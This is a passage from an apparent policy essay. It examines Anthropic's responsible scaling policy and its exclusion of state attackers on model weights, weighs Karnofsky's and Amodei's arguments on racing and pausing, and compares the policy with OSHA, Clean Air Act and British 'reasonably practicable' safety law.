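RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, illustrated the reasoning with numbers. In the example, things have an 80% chance of going well if a careful company develops powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. Stopping alone is then a bad bet for the careful company, even though it considers a 20% chance of disaster terrible.

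Karnofsky argues that one company *should not* pause, because the consequences would be worse. This is a serious argument, but it is different from "ought implies can." If he is right, a more important duty overrides the duty not to create vulnerable weights, just as the need to take someone to a hospital overrides the duty to keep a promise. The danger from those weights would remain even if the company accepted it to avoid a greater one, and the company should say so.

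METR's original proposal for responsible scaling policies, which Karnofsky quotes, let a developer continue despite unacceptable risks if others were racing ahead and it had tried everything else. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was "no longer safe." Karnofsky now thinks this wording was too dramatic, because it assumed that companies would know when the danger had become high. But a company that doesn't know whether the danger is high can still say so, which is different from saying that it expects the risk to be small.

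One weakness of the argument about rivals is that taking part in a race may speed it up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic induces other companies both to copy its safety practices and to race toward superintelligence. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate."

RogerDearnaley's numbers can show how much this matters. Suppose the careful company has a one-in-three chance of leading the race if it stays in. The chance that things go well is then (1/3 × 80%) + (2/3 × 60%) ≈ 67%, compared with 60% if it stops. If its participation also makes everyone hurry, and this lowers both the 80% and the 60% by 7 points, the total falls to about 60% and the advantage disappears. The one-in-three chance and the 7 points are invented, and nobody knows the real values. The example shows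 only that a company can't justify racing just by showing that it is more careful than its rivals.

Theft of model weights would also weaken one of Amodei's reasons against pausing, that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." If such a state can steal the leading model, an American company's lead protects much less than it seems to, because the state gets the model at about the same time without doing the expensive work. Security against states therefore matters more to this argument than to almost any other argument for building advanced AI. A defender could reply that a thief gets only one model, needs a great deal of computing power to use it, and falls behind again when the next model appears. That reply is reasonable if thefts are rare, but less so if the state can steal each new model.

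Finally, the argument counts against long pauses much more than against short ones. Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe any leading company would pause or slow down significantly because of such a policy. Anthropic did slow down alone, by an amount its chief executive called very substantial. This does not quite contradict Karnofsky, since the policy did not require the delay.

Amodei has argued since the autumn that the whole industry should slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) proposed three steps. Anthropic would take the first alone, by giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The second requires coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third requires coordination among governments. In November he proposed slowing AI development by law. According to ABC News, one way would be to block the training or release of sufficiently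 capable models "without corresponding improvements in safety and security." Johnson reports that Amodei preferred this to limits on computing power because it gives companies an incentive to build safer technology.

Such a law would require every company to secure its most capable models or not train them. Amodei therefore seems to accept the duty in its either-or form, provided that it binds everyone. The remaining dispute is about what a company should do before its competitors are bound too.

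### Whether unreachable targets do harm

Karnofsky's other argument is that a company should not set itself targets it can't reach, because they damage its judgment. For example, he felt pressure at Anthropic to find that its models lacked dangerous abilities. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he describes several other examples. Employees who think a requirement is unreasonable may satisfy its wording and neglect its purpose. Compliance often takes the people who care most about safety away from more useful projects. Their colleagues may come to resent safety rules in general. He says that preparing for ASL-4 had some of these effects. The goals were so remote that the company seemed to have to choose between long shots that would probably waste resources and gradual improvements made in the hope that it would not need ASL-4 soon.

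He compares the problem to running five kilometers, which he does faster when he tries to beat his own record than when he tries to beat the world record. If he is right, a standard limited to non-state attackers may have produced better security, even against states, than one that also covered states. Anthropic did meet ASL-3 in twenty months, and says it did so at a reasonable cost.

The principle that "ought implies can" is a good reason to give a company an achievable target, but not to describe that target as sufficient. Karnofsky agrees, and version 3.0 treats achievability and sufficiency separately.

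If feasibility did set the line, his argument also counts against the scope clause. Anthropic would then have chosen a target it could achieve but still presented it as enough to keep risk low. Its risk assessment would therefore have had to agree with what its security team could deliver, which is the kind of distortion he warns about.

Instead of lowering a demanding target, a company could let someone else judge whether it has met it. Outside evaluators do not lose revenue when they find that a model is dangerous, though they may still hesitate to report it if they depend on the company for access or fees. Johnson reports that METR, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now have evaluators inside Anthropic. Their presence might reduce the pressure on the company's assessments without changing its targets.

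### GovAI on keeping promises and being honest

In GovAI's analysis of version 3.0, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund reached a related conclusion. They describe three options that Anthropic had in early 2026. It could leave its promise to pause in place and honor it, which would mean falling behind. It could leave the promise in place and later use its exception for when competitors were careless, but it would then have a reason to argue that it was adding little risk even if it was adding a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its plans and the remaining danger. They preferred the third option because they think it is better "to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that won't be followed."

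Their view has some weight because they first reacted rather negatively and changed their minds after studying the new policy more closely. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they thought the company gave up less than it seemed to. A promise that a company won't keep may be worse than no promise, because governments and other companies may rely on it.

They raise several objections themselves. A company that had promised to pause would have faced public criticism for going ahead without adequate protection, and pausing would have been a credible sign that it took the danger seriously. If the company instead reports that risk is unacceptably high and releases the model anyway, the report will probably not have the same effect. Other developers may use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return. Under the new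 policy, Anthropic also still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

GovAI also points out that Anthropic's old policy started with strong requirements, which the company could relax if competitors were careless. Under the new policy, Anthropic starts with weaker requirements and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Both policies could lead to the same protection, but Anthropic used to have to justify doing less, and now someone else has to persuade it to do more.

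The list of three options is also incomplete. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum staff or budget for its safety goals. It could also have promised a limited delay, such as the six weeks it later accepted, before going ahead without being able to stop states. A company can make these promises even if it can't promise to stop states.

Honesty about limits helps a government that can pass a law or send experts, but it doesn't protect anyone a stolen model might harm in the meantime. If feasibility did set the line, Anthropic's policy did not meet this standard of honesty in 2025.

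### How safety law keeps the questions apart

Legislators and courts have long made rules for dangers that industry can't fully remove. The rules differ, but each separates the judgment of how dangerous something is from the judgment of what people can do about it.

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukemia, and the agency assumed that no level of a carcinogen was safe, so it set the limit as low as industry could manage. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1980. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for a plurality that OSHA first had to find that workers faced a *significant* risk at the existing level, and that a judgment about feasibility could not replace this finding. A year later, in a case about cotton dust, the Court held that "feasible" in the same law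 meant capable of being done, and that the agency did not have to show that the benefits of a limit outweighed its costs.

OSHA thus has to determine first whether the risk is significant, and then how far industry can reduce it. In 2016, it used this approach to set a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic meter of air for silica, a dust that scars the lungs and causes cancer. It stated that a significant risk remained at that level, but that most operations could not feasibly go lower. Employers and workers who read the rule learn that the permitted level isn't safe and why OSHA permits it.

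The Clean Air Act separates the questions more strictly. It requires the Environmental Protection Agency to limit common pollutants to levels that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected industry groups' argument that the agency should also have considered the cost of its limits. States can consider costs later, when they plan how to meet the limits. Los Angeles has failed to meet federal ozone limits for decades. The government has given it extra time but still lists the area as failing, even though nobody has found an affordable way to meet the limits.

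Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy resembles this arrangement, since it describes what would make the world safe without committing Anthropic to do it. But American states have a legal duty to plan for clean air, with deadlines and penalties, while no one has to carry out Anthropic's recommendations.

Keeping cost out of the first judgment has a drawback that supports Karnofsky. Some pollutants may do harm at any level, so science alone can't identify a safe level, and officials have to decide how much risk to accept. If the law forbids them to mention cost, they may consider it without saying so. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a similar problem in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995), arguing that agencies exaggerate the role of science in setting limits for toxic substances to avoid responsibility for policy choices. A company that presented a limit on its engineering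 as a finding about risk would do much the same.

British workplace safety law openly takes cost into account. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable," and regulators speak of making risks "as low as reasonably practicable." The courts had already defined the phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), after an unsupported stretch of mine roadway collapsed and killed a miner. Lord Justice Asquith wrote that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible." An employer had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could omit a precaution only if the sacrifice was *grossly* disproportionate to the risk. The employer has to prove this, and the regulator does not accept a company's own lack of money as a reason for omitting a precaution.

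In numbers, a company must take a precaution unless

cost > d × reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm,

where d is a factor greater than 1 that represents gross disproportion. British regulators have suggested values of up to about 10 for serious risks to the public.

Suppose, for illustration, that protection against states would lower the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, and that the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage. The expected benefit is $1 billion a year, and with d = 10 the company would have to spend up to $10 billion a year on the protection. If the protection lowered the chance by only 1 in 10 million, the company would have to spend no more than $10 million a year. SL4 might be required in the first case and excused in the second, so the answer depends on the estimate of risk as well as the cost of SL4.

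The British rule also has an upper limit. Outside exceptional circumstances, the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, treats some risks as unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce them. If an employer can't reduce such a risk, it has to stop the activity. The regulator therefore considers the option of not building when the danger is great enough, and doesn't treat it as an extreme demand.

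Unlike a company's voluntary policy, these laws bind all competitors in a country, so an employer that obeys them does not fall behind domestic rivals. This difference favors Anthropic, since it makes the laws a better guide to how a company should describe its choices than to how much it should sacrifice alone.

### A scope clause written this way

A scope clause on the model of the silica rule would keep its reasons apart. If feasibility set the line, it might have read roughly as follows:

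> This standard does not cover state programs that specifically target the company. We expect the model would add little to what most of these programs can do themselves, but we have tested this only for expert teams, and we have not estimated the chance that a state would pass the weights on to others. We could not make theft by such programs unlikely before the planned release. We estimate that doing so would take [number] years and [share] of our staff and computing power. We considered delaying the model or deleting its weights, and decided against it because [reasons]. A significant risk may remain. Governments could help reduce it by [forms of help].

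Anthropic could have written most of this in May 2025. It knew what it had tested and that it remained vulnerable to states, and it could have made at least a rough estimate of the time and cost. It has since published several parts of this in its February 2026 Risk Report and in version 3.0 of the policy.

A capable intelligence service would not learn much from such a clause, although a company might object that it reveals weaknesses. The original clause already named the attackers it did not cover, and an estimate of how long better defenses will take would add little. A more serious problem is legal and commercial, because after a theft the company's customers, investors and opponents in court could all quote the sentence about the remaining risk. Since the company therefore has a reason to prefer the claim that states have little to gain, its readers have grounds to ask for the evidence.
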